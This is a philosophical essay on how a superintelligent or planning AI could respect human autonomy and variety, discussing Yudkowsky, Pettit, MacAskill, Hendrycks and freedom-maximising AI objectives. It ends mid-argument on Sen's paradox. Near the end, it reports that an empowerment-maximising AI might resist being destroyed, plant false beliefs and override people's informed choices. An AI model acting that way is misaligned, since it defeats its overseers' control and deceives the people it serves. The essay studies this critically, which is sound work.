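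A crew that ignores its captain's shouts because he told it to beforehand is overriding what he wants now, but it is very different from a planner who ties people up without asking. Still, having earlier instructions doesn't always settle whether to follow them or the new ones. Suppose a medical student asks an AI assistant to hide anything that might tempt her to leave medicine. Two years later she comes across a book of poems and asks the assistant to lift the block. She may be giving in to a passing temptation, or she may have learned something about herself. Wall thinks autonomy gives people an interest both in sticking to their plans and in being open to revising them. If the assistant always obeyed the earlier request, she would be trapped, but if it always obeyed the latest one, the block would be useless. She could avoid part of the problem by asking for a waiting period, so that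 the assistant lifts the block only if she still wants it lifted after a month.

### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* is about help from something far more intelligent than the people it helps. Human helpers can't foresee or control every detail of someone's life, so they leave her plenty to do for herself. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent helper could harm her by making her choices irrelevant to how her life turns out. It could also harm her if she came to rely on it so completely that she stopped trying, as some heirs to enormous trust funds do.

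To illustrate the loss of relevance, he imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250, and you earn the rest as predicted. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your efforts made no difference, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the full million.

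Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever it expects you to earn, so you end up with $1,999,750. The second AI gives you four thousand times as much, but on the second view it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still leaves you a dollar richer. The table adds other levels of earnings, assuming the AI always predicts correctly.

| You earn | AI ensures at least $1,000,000 | AI always gives $1,000,000 | AI ensures exactly $1,999,750 |
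|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,999,750 |

Welfare systems face a similar problem. If a government tops up everyone's income to a fixed minimum, a person below that minimum who earns an extra dollar loses a dollar in benefits. If the government instead pays everyone the same sum, she keeps the extra dollar, minus any tax.

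The comparison isn't exact, because the AI hands over its $250 before you start work. If you then stayed in bed, you would have only $250. So whether your effort matters depends on whether we hold the gift fixed when we imagine you staying in bed. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box containing a thousand. Some people take both boxes, because the closed box is already either full or empty. Others, including Yudkowsky, take only the closed box and reason as if its contents depended on their decision.

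We can avoid that dispute if the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up any shortfall. Nearly everyone will then agree that earnings below a million don't change how much you end up with. Someone who takes both boxes can accept this and still deny that the $250 made your work pointless.

The last column of the table raises another difficulty. If you earn $999,750, an AI whose goal is for you to have exactly $1,999,750 gives you a million dollars, just as the unconditional AI does. On Yudkowsky's second view, only one of these AIs is objectionable, so the view seems to depend on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. Yudkowsky accepts this, saying that people may care about the journey as well as the destination. A commenter under the essay gives a simpler explanation, that the difference lies in what each AI would have done if you had worked more or less.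 The two AIs behave identically only in the third row of the table.

An unconditional gift of $1 million may still harm you in the other way that worries Yudkowsky. Your choices would keep their full effect, but you would have less reason to make an effort. A gift of $250 would hardly change your habits if you knew nothing about the AI's policy. To avoid both dangers, a helper might do better to offer a smaller unconditional gift.

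### Rules people can learn

Yudkowsky suggests that the helper should improve the rules of the world and otherwise stay out of people's lives. He got the idea from the legal doctrine of precedent, which binds judges to earlier decisions. He had assumed the doctrine expressed respect for the past, and was surprised to learn that its main purpose is to make the law predictable, so that people can plan around it.

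He observes that people pray to gods for favours, but nobody asks gravity to make an exception for an aeroplane. They learn how gravity works and design the aeroplane around it. A world with better rules could be much kinder than ours, and people could still use those rules to shape their own futures if the rules were stable and simple enough to understand. Such rules would avoid the fault of the $250 gift, because they wouldn't change to cancel out what a particular person does.

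Another commenter doubts that good rules could be so simple. Gravity acts on mass, but applying a rule that no fall may kill a child requires telling children from sacks of flour, and falls from other accidents. That might take something like a mind, and people would then be living with a meddling god after all. A reply in the same discussion points out that people can often predict a judge because they think in similar ways, even though a judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of physics. So a rule that is hard to write down can still be easy to anticipate, though this helps only if the helper applies its rules much as a human judge would.

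### Acting on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had earlier proposed a way to decide what such a helper should do. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, but says his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. A friend could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. All but the last could get Fred his diamond, but only some let him make an informed decision.

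Yudkowsky wanted to extend this idea from Fred to humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where their wishes agreed. Three things could make it hesitate:

- Spread: it can't predict what someone would want. She might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
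- Muddle: her wishes conflict. She might not want a banana if she had one, and complain if she didn't.
- Distance: her present self would struggle to understand or accept the extrapolated wish.

A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%, so agreement would not be a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should perhaps stop us from destroying all cheesecake, but it should not fill our lives with it. Where humanity's course was unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

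He also hoped that the result would be a small set of understandable background rules, not an AI that managed every detail of people's lives. But he would not program in this preference, or even a list of rights, because he expected to make mistakes. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He preferred to let humanity's extrapolated wishes settle these questions, and admitted that a large majority might then vote to disenfranchise everyone else. As a possible safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

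Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat one another this way. He thought that if Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. But he thought an AI should go further, since a genie that warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would not have helped him. Mill, by contrast, would let the man cross the bridge once he knew the danger.

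Developers of AI systems already face a milder version of this problem when a user's instructions don't match what she seems to want. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* listed human agency as one of five values for the company's models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

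### Being predicted and deciding

The obvious objection to Yudkowsky's proposal is that an AI could predict people's choices perfectly without anyone having chosen. Yudkowsky replied in a mailing list message that the collective volition would itself make the decisions about the AI, rather than being something external that an independent AI tried to satisfy. So humanity would in effect be acting through it.

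This is easiest to accept when the prediction stays close to what people already think. A health service that drains a malarial marsh without asking each resident is doing what nearly all of them would choose, and few would feel that it had taken control of their lives. Wall, following Sen, describes a person who always gets what she would choose, and gets it because she would choose it, but has no control herself. She is better placed than Marta, whose trade matched her wishes only by luck. The woman in world B is in the same position as Wall's person. If she would have picked another school, the planner would have assigned that one, so her life depends on her preferences in the way that Yudkowsky's $250 example seems to require. If she still lacks something, it must be making the decision herself.

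Prediction can't replace some decisions. A man who knows for certain that a woman would accept his proposal is not yet engaged to her, and a surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation must still get her consent if she is awake. A hedonist can say that we insist on asking because people make mistakes and abuse their power, and that we would insist less if predictions were perfect. That may be true of surgery, but not of marriage, since part of what the man wants is for her to say yes. Scanlon's representative value applies to marriage, as it did to the husband's scarf, but not to the marsh, because draining it expresses nothing about any particular resident.

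There may also be nothing to predict until a person decides. If there is no correct way to weigh the goods of medicine against those of music, a wiser helper can't give a better answer to a woman torn between the two careers. Nozick, whom Wall quotes, thought that people express their individuality in such choices. Yudkowsky's AI would leave these choices open if it found enough spread in its predictions of what people would want.

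But unpredictability is a poor test of which choices to leave to people. A devout woman who has wanted to be a nun since childhood may be very predictable, and it would be odd if her certainty gave her less claim to decide for herself. Yudkowsky can answer that the AI would also consider her wish to decide, since he expects it to find that humans value self-reliance. He says he needs to make his own decisions even when they conflict with the extrapolation, so that he can one day "grow up and vote". He also thinks an AI that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would hurt them by discouraging them from working out their own philosophies.

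If most people would want to run their own lives, the AI would probably let them. Someone who thinks choice is good in itself might find nothing wrong with the resulting world. But people would be making their own decisions only because the AI had predicted that they would want to.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition, who define freedom as the absence of a master, would object to that dependence. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that a slave is unfree even if her master is so kind that he never interferes with her. He still dominates her, because he could interfere at will.

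Some of what is wrong with the slave's situation is practical. She may flatter her master to keep him kind, and he may sell her or lose his temper. Nobody would flatter an AI they hadn't noticed, and an AI with reliably good motives would never lose its temper. Many people would still object, because the slave does as she likes only with someone else's permission. Even so, she may choose her work, her friends and her religion, and may choose more of her life than many free people do. Her case is therefore better evidence for a right not to have a master than for choice being valuable in itself. It also helps explain why the puppet master troubles people more than the apprenticeship office does.

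Yudkowsky's AI might be a master. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a liberal view on which no agent may impose its values on others, even a superintelligence confident that it has found the right ones. According to the essay, this view conflicts with any central AI that extrapolates everyone's preferences. The two might lead to similar worlds if most people would, on reflection, want liberal institutions, but they would still differ on who had the authority to decide.

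Yudkowsky could reply that his AI has no values of its own to impose and can't interfere at will, because its design forces it to follow humanity's wishes. This reply has force because Pettit himself allowed that interference doesn't dominate people if it has to track their interests and ideas. But in his later work Pettit put more weight on people's control over whoever interferes with them, and humanity would have little control over this AI at first. The Last Judge could stop the AI only before it started, and the AI would not explain itself. Yudkowsky expected direct votes to take over as people grew wiser, but the AI's own extrapolation would determine when they were ready.

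Wall is less troubled by interference in itself. He argues that losing an option to an unjust threat is somewhat worse than losing it to bad weather, but that the difference is large only when the threat comes from someone closely involved in a person's life, such as a spouse or an employer. For most citizens, a distant government's unjust laws are more like natural obstacles. On this view, an AI that kept to a few impersonal rules would be much less objectionable than one that managed each person's career and friendships, even if both had the same power.

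A republican would object to the power itself, because if the AI can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, people depend on its restraint, even if it rarely changes anything. The AI could end that dependence by making the rules permanent, but then nobody, including the AI, could correct a bad one. If people could change the rules, they would have no master, but they could make the rules worse, and the AI would have to let them.

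## Why do some theories of value recommend the same life for everyone?

The planner of world B arranges the lives of people who already exist. A planner who could also create people would have to decide how much their lives should differ. If total utilitarianism is true, it may be best for them to differ very little.

Suppose this planner has 1,000 units of computing power and two designs for digital minds that run as software. An A-mind uses 2 units and enjoys 10 units of well-being over its life, while a B-mind uses 3 and enjoys 12. Each unit of computing power therefore yields 5 units of well-being when it runs A-minds and 4 when it runs B-minds. If the planner makes only A-minds, total well-being is 5,000, and every unit of power moved to B-minds lowers the total by 1. The last A-mind adds as much well-being as the first, so switching to B-minds never helps. The result is a monoculture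 of 500 identical A-minds, even though a B-mind would have a better life than any of them.

Human societies have never faced this choice, because nobody can copy a person, and governments that impose uniformity usually make people less happy. Software would remove those limits. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) argues that for computer emulations of human brains, scanning one brain and copying the result N times would probably take far less work than scanning N brains. Any work to make the emulation run faster would also speed up every copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that mass-produced digital minds could benefit so much from resources that they would have a stronger claim to them than any human.

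### Variety and Homogeneity

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the problem extends well beyond total utilitarianism. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, he compares two worlds with equally vast populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike in body, character, talents or achievements. The best lives are only slightly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same history.

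MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two principles that nearly all theories of population ethics accept imply the opposite:

- Pareto: if the same individuals exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, then that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

The argument is easiest to follow with three people.

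1. In Variety, a fisherman has a well-being of 98, a mathematician 99 and a dancer 100.
2. Variety* contains the same three lives, except that the fisherman and the mathematician also have 100. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
3. Homogeneity contains three copies of the dancer, each with 100. By Anonymity, Homogeneity and Variety* are equally good.
4. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

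None of these steps involves adding up people's well-being. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a newsletter summary of the draft, MacAskill observes that theories based on average well-being also prefer Homogeneity. So do egalitarian theories, since everyone in Homogeneity is equally well off.

A believer in variety can agree that Variety* improves on Variety, because the fisherman still fishes and the mathematician still proves theorems. But they would object to Anonymity's implication that nothing is lost if two more dancers replace them. MacAskill therefore limits Anonymity to worlds with the same mix of lives. He has to limit Pareto too. Suppose the fisherman and the mathematician would each be slightly happier as dancers. If both switch, they gain and nobody loses, but the world becomes less varied, and a believer in variety must accept that it may be worse.

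One commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubts that the copies in Homogeneity could be so well off. The dancer's husband and friends don't exist there, so every copy of her must be deceived about them, as if she were in Nozick's experience machine. A hedonist won't mind, but anyone who thinks real friendship is part of well-being will rate the copies' lives lower. This is a good objection to copying individuals, but a planner could copy a whole town, friendships included, and Kent allows for emulating entire communities. A billion identical towns seem less bleak than a billion identical dancers, so some of the horror at Homogeneity is probably a reaction to loneliness and illusion. Another commenter asks why several kinds of life couldn't tie for best. They could, but total utilitarianism would then be indifferent between a mixture of them and a monoculture of any one.

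### Is variety good in itself?

Variety is useful because a varied society comes up with more new ideas, and because a planner who isn't sure which lives are good would be unwise to choose only one. MacAskill accepts this but thinks Variety would be better even without these advantages, and the Forethought draft gives four arguments for this view.

One argument for variety appeals directly to intuition. A moment of love or insight might be so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. A planner could create that moment, but if another is very slightly better for the same resources, the planner repeats the other one almost endlessly and never creates yours. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss. He connects it with the "principle of plenitude", the old idea that a perfect God would create many kinds of worthwhile being instead of only the best kind.

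Kent had described a similar intuition. In Kent's example, Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. Computers could then run the rest of Alice's life a billion times, or run a billion different people's lives once each. The emulations are sealed off from the world and from one another, so no copy of Alice ever learns about the others. Kent finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion Alices would be less good. But Kent also notes that this option gives Alice a billion lives and Bob none, which seems unfair to Bob. MacAskill's comparison avoids this problem because nobody in it is waiting to be saved.

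In *The Saturation View*, a later post that answers his critics, MacAskill also argues from what we want within our own lives. He asks readers to imagine an extremely long life, which they could fill with many wonderful experiences or with repeats of the single best one. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if they were guaranteed not to get bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by asking how good it would be to live through every life in it. By that test, a world where everyone lives the same life resembles a long life spent repeating one experience.

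A commenter on *The Saturation View*, a repost of these replies, would choose the better experience every time, as long as no memory of it remained. People sometimes wish they could forget a film so they could see it again for the first time. Another commenter objects that we judge a life as a whole in a way that we don't judge populations. That seems right, because many of us want our lives to develop, with later parts building on earlier ones, and a collection of strangers doesn't develop in that sense, however varied it is.

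The third argument is that lives and experiences may matter most the first time they exist, as some other goods seem to. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its replicas, and reaching the South Pole first was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time. But these examples rely on originality. Making a replica of *David* takes no invention, and later explorers had their predecessors' maps. If a sculptor who had never heard of Michelangelo carved an identical statue, her achievement would be just as impressive. The copies in Homogeneity are more like her than like the makers of replicas, since none of them is imitating another.

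Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps solve other problems in population ethics. We need the details of his theory to assess this argument.

### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill assigns every experience a type, which includes whether it is awe or amusement, how complex it is and what it is about, but not how good it is. He pictures the types as points on a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each point has a lamp above it, and a good experience sends current to the lamp for its own type and to the lamps nearby. More current makes a point brighter, but each extra unit adds less light than the one before, and the brightness never exceeds a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the total light on the wheel, minus a similar total for suffering.

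If there is no suffering and the types are too far apart to light each other's points, a simplified version of the formula is

V = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + …

where x₁ is the total well-being in type 1, and so on. The function f is concave, which means that it rises ever more slowly, and bounded, which means that it never passes a certain limit. (The full theory replaces the sum with an integral over a continuous space of types, and some regions can contribute more than others.)

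For example, let f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and suppose a world contains ten units of well-being. Total utilitarianism gives this world a value of 10 however the units are spread.

| How the ten units are spread | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in one type | 1 − e^(−10) | 1.00 |
| Five in each of two types | 2 × (1 − e^(−5)) | 1.99 |
| Two in each of five types | 5 × (1 − e^(−2)) | 4.32 |
| One in each of ten types | 10 × (1 − e^(−1)) | 6.32 |

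Under this function, the first unit of well-being in a type is worth 0.63, and the tenth is worth less than 0.0001. A world with 0.7 units in each of two types scores 1.01, which is more than any amount of well-being in a single type can score. So on this view, 1.4 units split evenly between two types would be better than a million in one.

MacAskill avoids such results at ordinary scales by suggesting that saturation comes very late. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the limit. For tiny amounts, f is almost a straight line, so 0.02 units are worth 0.0198 in one type and 0.0199 when split between two. If everyone who has ever lived falls in that range, total utilitarianism is a very good approximation for now. A newsletter commenter with an identical twin asks whether the two of them have less moral worth than other people. On this assumption,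 the difference is negligible.

The theory needs a measure of similarity as well as a list of types. Kent explains that if we told a powerful AI only that identical lives have no separate value, it might fill the universe with lives that differ by the shade of a single pixel. We would have to tell it that near-copies add little too, and then specify how similar lives must be to count as near-copies. Kent admits that any answer is contentious, because a measure of similarity might imply that some groups of living people are alike enough to count for less. MacAskill says he chose his measure of distance to produce plausible verdicts, and leaves open whether it corresponds to any independent fact about similarity.

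### What the theory solves, and what does the solving

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that total utilitarianism leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of wonderful lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. The Saturation View avoids this conclusion if barely good experiences, however many there are, can light only a small part of the wheel.

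That is an extra assumption, and valuing variety doesn't by itself justify it. MacAskill defends it partly because some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good versions, and partly because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *The Saturation View* describes lives with great joy and great suffering that almost cancel out. Such lives would be barely worth living, but their joys could cover the whole wheel. MacAskill accepts that his view allows this version of the Repugnant Conclusion and says he doesn't find it repugnant.

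He could avoid this case by applying the theory to whole lives instead of experiences, and denying that these lives differ in any valuable way. But then it would be better to help someone with an unusual life than someone worse off with an ordinary one, even if the worse-off person would gain more.

The theory also rules out some extreme gambles. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value should give up a guaranteed paradise for a minuscule chance of a large enough population. If value has a maximum, a sufficiently small chance can never outweigh a paradise that already comes close to that maximum. This follows from the maximum and would hold without any concern for variety, so MacAskill's last argument supports a maximum more than it supports variety. As a newsletter commenter notes, a logarithm also gives diminishing returns to copies but has no maximum, and it brings back the Repugnant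 Conclusion.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a harsher penalty for repetition. In this theory, a community weighs each being's well-being by how much of the community's own pattern of memories, relationships and values that being carries. Beings who carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it. If n identical people carry the whole pattern between them, each gets a weight of 1/n. If each has well-being w, their combined value is n × (1/n) × w = w, the same as for one of them alone. On the Saturation View, by contrast, a second copy is worth almost as much as the first. Hendrycks uses the penalty to explain what is wrong with Nietzsche's "last men", a safe and contented population of interchangeable people.

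The two theories have opposite implications for strange new minds, so people who agree that sameness is bad can still disagree about which differences are worth having. On Hendrycks's theory, minds that share none of a community's history count for little, and AI systems should not have much autonomy until they have become part of the community. On MacAskill's theory, such minds would add a kind of value that is so far missing, and a future with only human-like lives might achieve a small fraction of the value that is possible, however diverse those lives were.

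### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. He argues in a comment on the newsletter that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better, so the added variety benefits nobody.

MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about whether each person would be better off in Variety. If Pareto rules out this claim, it also rules out the idea that art, knowledge or the natural environment has value beyond the good it does people. He also returns to the case of a person who picks many different experiences within her own life. Some of her future moments are less good than they could have been, but this is no real objection to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. He suggests that perhaps, morally speaking, "we are all living one life".

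The comparison with art and nature is fair, and Thornley would presumably reject those values too. The comparison with a single life is less convincing, because a woman can look back on her varied life and be glad of it, but nobody lives through the whole world. Another newsletter commenter objects that the Saturation View ignores the separateness of persons, since it makes the value of your joy depend on whether strangers have already felt the same.

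Thornley's objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to the original pair of worlds. An exact copy of the dancer, with her body, character and memories, would hardly be the same person as the fisherman. If the fisherman doesn't exist in Homogeneity, he isn't worse off in Variety. But the objection has its full force when the fisherman himself would be happier if he took up dancing. Someone who values variety may then have to hope that he keeps fishing, even though he will never notice the variety this preserves.

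Some people don't feel that Variety is better, and MacAskill concedes that his view probably won't persuade them. He asks them to consider repetition in their own lives and the other problems with total utilitarianism, but he doesn't claim that his view is better overall. One commenter on the reposted replies says that a good experience would still be good if a clone had already had the same one last week. MacAskill can agree that it is just as good for the person who has it, but he denies that it must add as much to the value of the world. A sceptic will ask what the world's value could consist in, other than how good experiences are for the people who have them.

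### Cheap suffering

MacAskill considers suffering the biggest difficulty for his view. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once a world contains enough of one kind, adding more makes it hardly any worse. With the illustrative function, 10 units of one kind of suffering contribute −0.99995 to a world's value, and another 10 units lower the value by less than 0.00005. A new kind of pleasure amounting to only 0.0001 units raises it by about 0.0001. Doubling the suffering to gain a pleasure one hundred-thousandth the size of the added suffering would therefore improve the world.

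He could instead let suffering add up without limit while keeping the cap on happiness. But then a world of bliss would be worse than a world of pure torment if it also contained enough lives very slightly worse than nothing. Tiny chances of vast suffering would also dominate every decision, which brings back the gambling problem.

MacAskill suggests that the cap on suffering could be astronomically high, so that extra suffering would count for little only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical victims. He adds that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem when we are uncertain how much suffering exists elsewhere. In the Forethought draft, he also considers whether a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats the worst of them. He weakly feels that it is, but says the view could treat all suffering as a single type. That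 would not solve the problem, because all suffering would then count towards the same cap.

A very high cap makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it. Torture is just as bad for a victim even if a trillion others have suffered in the same way. Cases like this make it hardest to accept a value that belongs to the pattern rather than to anyone in it.

### Can a theorist draw the map?

Other critics agree that Variety is better but doubt that any formula can explain why. In the essay *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists interested in philosophy, argues that MacAskill repeats total utilitarianism's basic mistake of treating the value of a future as something a theorist can compute from outside. The essay argues that people find out what is worth wanting by living, arguing and trying things, as Mill thought. What they learn is scattered among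 families, traders and craftsmen, and much of it can't be written down. The essay also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. If so, nobody can map all good experiences in advance.

The Cosmos Institute also complains that MacAskill fits his map to his own intuitions and so gets the answers he wants. He is open about this, and philosophers often test a theory by whether it matches their considered judgements. But avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence for his map, since he drew the map partly to avoid it.

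The argument from scattered knowledge shows that nobody could run a world by this formula, but not that the formula is false. The essay says that some futures are much better than others, and that claim also requires some way of comparing them. Someone could accept the Saturation View as a standard and still leave the exploring to free people, because no actual planner knows where the good experiences are, though this doesn't settle whether free people would end up anywhere near the best future. The omniscient planner of world B would not need their help, so the argument from scattered knowledge, like Mill's argument from experiments in living, makes freedom an instrumental good.

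### Variety without choice

The Cosmos Institute quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt, whose words Mill used as the epigraph to *On Liberty*. Humboldt thought that people need freedom to develop, but that even the freest person will be held back if everyone's situation is the same. He therefore treated freedom and variety as separate conditions. MacAskill's theory includes only variety. It calculates the value of a world from the type and quality of each experience, regardless of who decided that the experience should happen. A planner could therefore achieve the highest possible score by designing every life, sending one person to a monastery and another to sea, without letting anyone choose their own.

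Freedom of choice and variety can easily conflict. Anna wants to take over her parents' farm. If there are already enough farmers, a planner who cares about variety has a reason to send her to work in a pharmacy instead, even if she would be slightly happier on the farm. Free people might also all choose the same life. MacAskill imagines future beings who each look for the best life and settle on the same one. If they valued variety, he suggests, they might agree to live in different ways, much as people agree to pay for other public goods. Such an agreement would respect the choices of everyone who joined it. But those who didn't care about variety would have no reason to join, and the others would have to tolerate them or force them to live differently.

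A monoculture can contain plenty of choice, too. Each of Kent's emulated Alices could compare two careers and pick one for her own reasons. They would all pick the same career, because they and their surroundings are identical, but none of them would be deciding for another. If choosing is good in itself, every Alice has that good. (Someone who thinks that free choice is impossible in a deterministic world will disagree, but would say the same about a single Alice.)

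A defender of the Saturation View might try to include choice by treating chosen and assigned lives as different types. If types are defined by experience, as MacAskill prefers, Ines and Marta still lived the same type of life, because their lives as carpenters felt the same, even though only Ines's application determined her trade. If types are defined by the whole life, chosen and assigned carpentry would be different types, so a world in which everyone had chosen would be missing a type. Strangely, a planner could then improve that world by assigning some people good lives they had not chosen.

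Choice could also count as part of well-being, as Wall thinks autonomy does. The formula would then include it, but only in the way it includes pleasure or friendship, with the same diminishing returns. Once enough similar people were running their own lives, the next one running hers would add little to the value of the world.

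## Can choice be one of the things to be maximised?

If choosing is a terminal good, a planner can add it to the list of things to produce. She would give joy, freedom and every other terminal good a weight, and bring about the future with the largest weighted total. Maximising does not require there to be only one terminal good, so the conflict between letting people choose and producing the best outcome might disappear once freedom is part of the outcome.

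### Joy and freedom on one budget

Suppose the planner has 100 units of resources. A unit spent on joy yields 1.1 units of value, and a unit spent on freedom yields 1.0, perhaps by keeping a second school open so that families have a choice. If these returns stay constant, every unit she moves from joy to freedom lowers the total by 0.1. She should spend everything on joy, even though she counts freedom as a good in itself and spending on it yields almost as much value. A small change in the returns can reverse this plan. If a unit spent on joy yielded 0.99 instead of 1.1, she should spend everything on freedom.

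Now suppose that returns diminish, so that j units spent on joy yield 1.1√j and f units spent on freedom yield √f. The total is largest when the last unit spent on each adds the same amount:

1.1 / (2√j) = 1 / (2√f), so j / f = 1.1² = 1.21

She should then spend about 55 units on joy and 45 on freedom.

| Plan | Total with constant returns | Total with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on joy | 110 | 11.0 |
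| 55 on joy, 45 on freedom | 105.5 | 14.9 |
| 100 on freedom | 100 | 10.0 |

This plan is much less sensitive to small errors. If joy yielded 0.99 instead of 1.1, its share would fall only from 55 to about 49. But freedom can still get very little. If joy were ten times as productive as freedom, joy would get 99 of the 100 units.

Choice plausibly has diminishing returns within a life, since a woman's first alternative to an arranged marriage matters far more than a 24th flavour of jam. Diminishing returns are less plausible across lives, because her freedom isn't worth less when her neighbour is free too. If returns diminish only within each life, and everyone is alike, a planner maximising the combined value of joy and freedom should still give everyone the same mixture of the two.

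But people given identical packages may still lead different lives. If the planner spends 45 units on freedom, people will use it in different ways that she hasn't chosen. The claim that a maximised future must be uniform therefore depends both on constant returns and on a winning good that the planner can produce in the same way for everyone. Freedom isn't such a good, although pleasure might be.

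The example also assumes that joy and freedom have an exchange rate. A value pluralist who denies this can tell the planner not to waste resources, but can't tell her how to divide them. And if other goods lose their value without freedom, as Pellegrino thinks, she should multiply the two quantities instead of adding them. Even with constant returns, she would then spend 50 units on each, because a plan with no freedom would be worth nothing.

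### Maximising freedom alone

If someone wanted to maximise freedom and nothing else, the results would depend on how they added it up. Suppose they count everyone's options. A million people with 1,000 options each have a billion between them, while a billion people with two options each have two billion. The second world ranks higher, although nobody in it has much freedom. This is the Repugnant Conclusion with options in place of well-being, and it gives a planner a reason to create more people instead of giving existing people more freedom.

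Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more careful measure as a goal for AI systems. They measure a person's power by roughly how many different goals she could reach, whatever she wants. Someone who is sure to reach any one of k goals she might pick has log₂ k "bits" of power, so one goal gives her 0 bits, two give her 1 and eight give her 3. Goals she might fail to reach count for less. With the setting Heitzig and Potham favour, four goals she would reach half the time count for no more than one she is sure to reach.

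They combine people's power with the formula

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I₁ is the first person's power, and so on. The number ξ sets how much priority the least powerful people get. Giving more power to someone who already has plenty hardly changes P, so the AI would usually divide resources equally between two people, even if each unit of resources always added the same number of bits.

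The formula gives only limited protection to a person's last choice. Suppose ξ = 2 and the AI takes away one of a man's two options. If three other people also have two options each, nothing the AI gives them can make up for this. But if there are four such people and each goes from two options to five, the sum in brackets falls from 1.25 to 1.16 and P rises, so the AI should take away the man's only choice to enlarge theirs. With ξ = 10 it would need 1,024 beneficiaries, so a larger ξ makes such sacrifices rarer but does not rule them out.

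Creating a person whose power is limited raises a simple total but lowers this score. With ξ = 1, one person with two options gives a score of 1, while two such people give a score of 0. Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed population and warn that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

They also expect some awkward behaviour. The AI would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because those who relied on its help would lose power permanently. It might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them into a stand-off. It would withhold the means of self-harm from anyone it thought likely to use them. An AI that maximised a man's future freedom might also stop him from crossing the unsafe bridge even if he knew the danger, whereas Mill would let him cross. Heitzig and Potham reply that such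 effects occur only when they increase people's power overall, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply will reassure only people who already think power is the right thing to maximise.

Another way to measure freedom is to count the further decisions a choice leads to. By this measure, learning the piano offers more freedom than going for a swim, because a pianist has to choose an instrument, a teacher and a repertoire. But someone who maximised this number would always prefer another decision to a final result, so with unlimited time she would keep preparing and never play.

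Increasing one person's freedom can easily restrict another's, even in a simple simulation. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds containing a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happened next, without giving it information about anyone's goals. They then compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and exact objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

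This assistant served only the user. If it instead maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, it would still reduce the bystander's influence whenever that gave the user a larger gain.

### Prude and Lewd

Perhaps the planner should stop measuring freedom, rank outcomes by what people prefer, and leave each person some small matter to decide alone. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no ranking can always do this. He asked for three things:

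- The method works whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher. (This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.)
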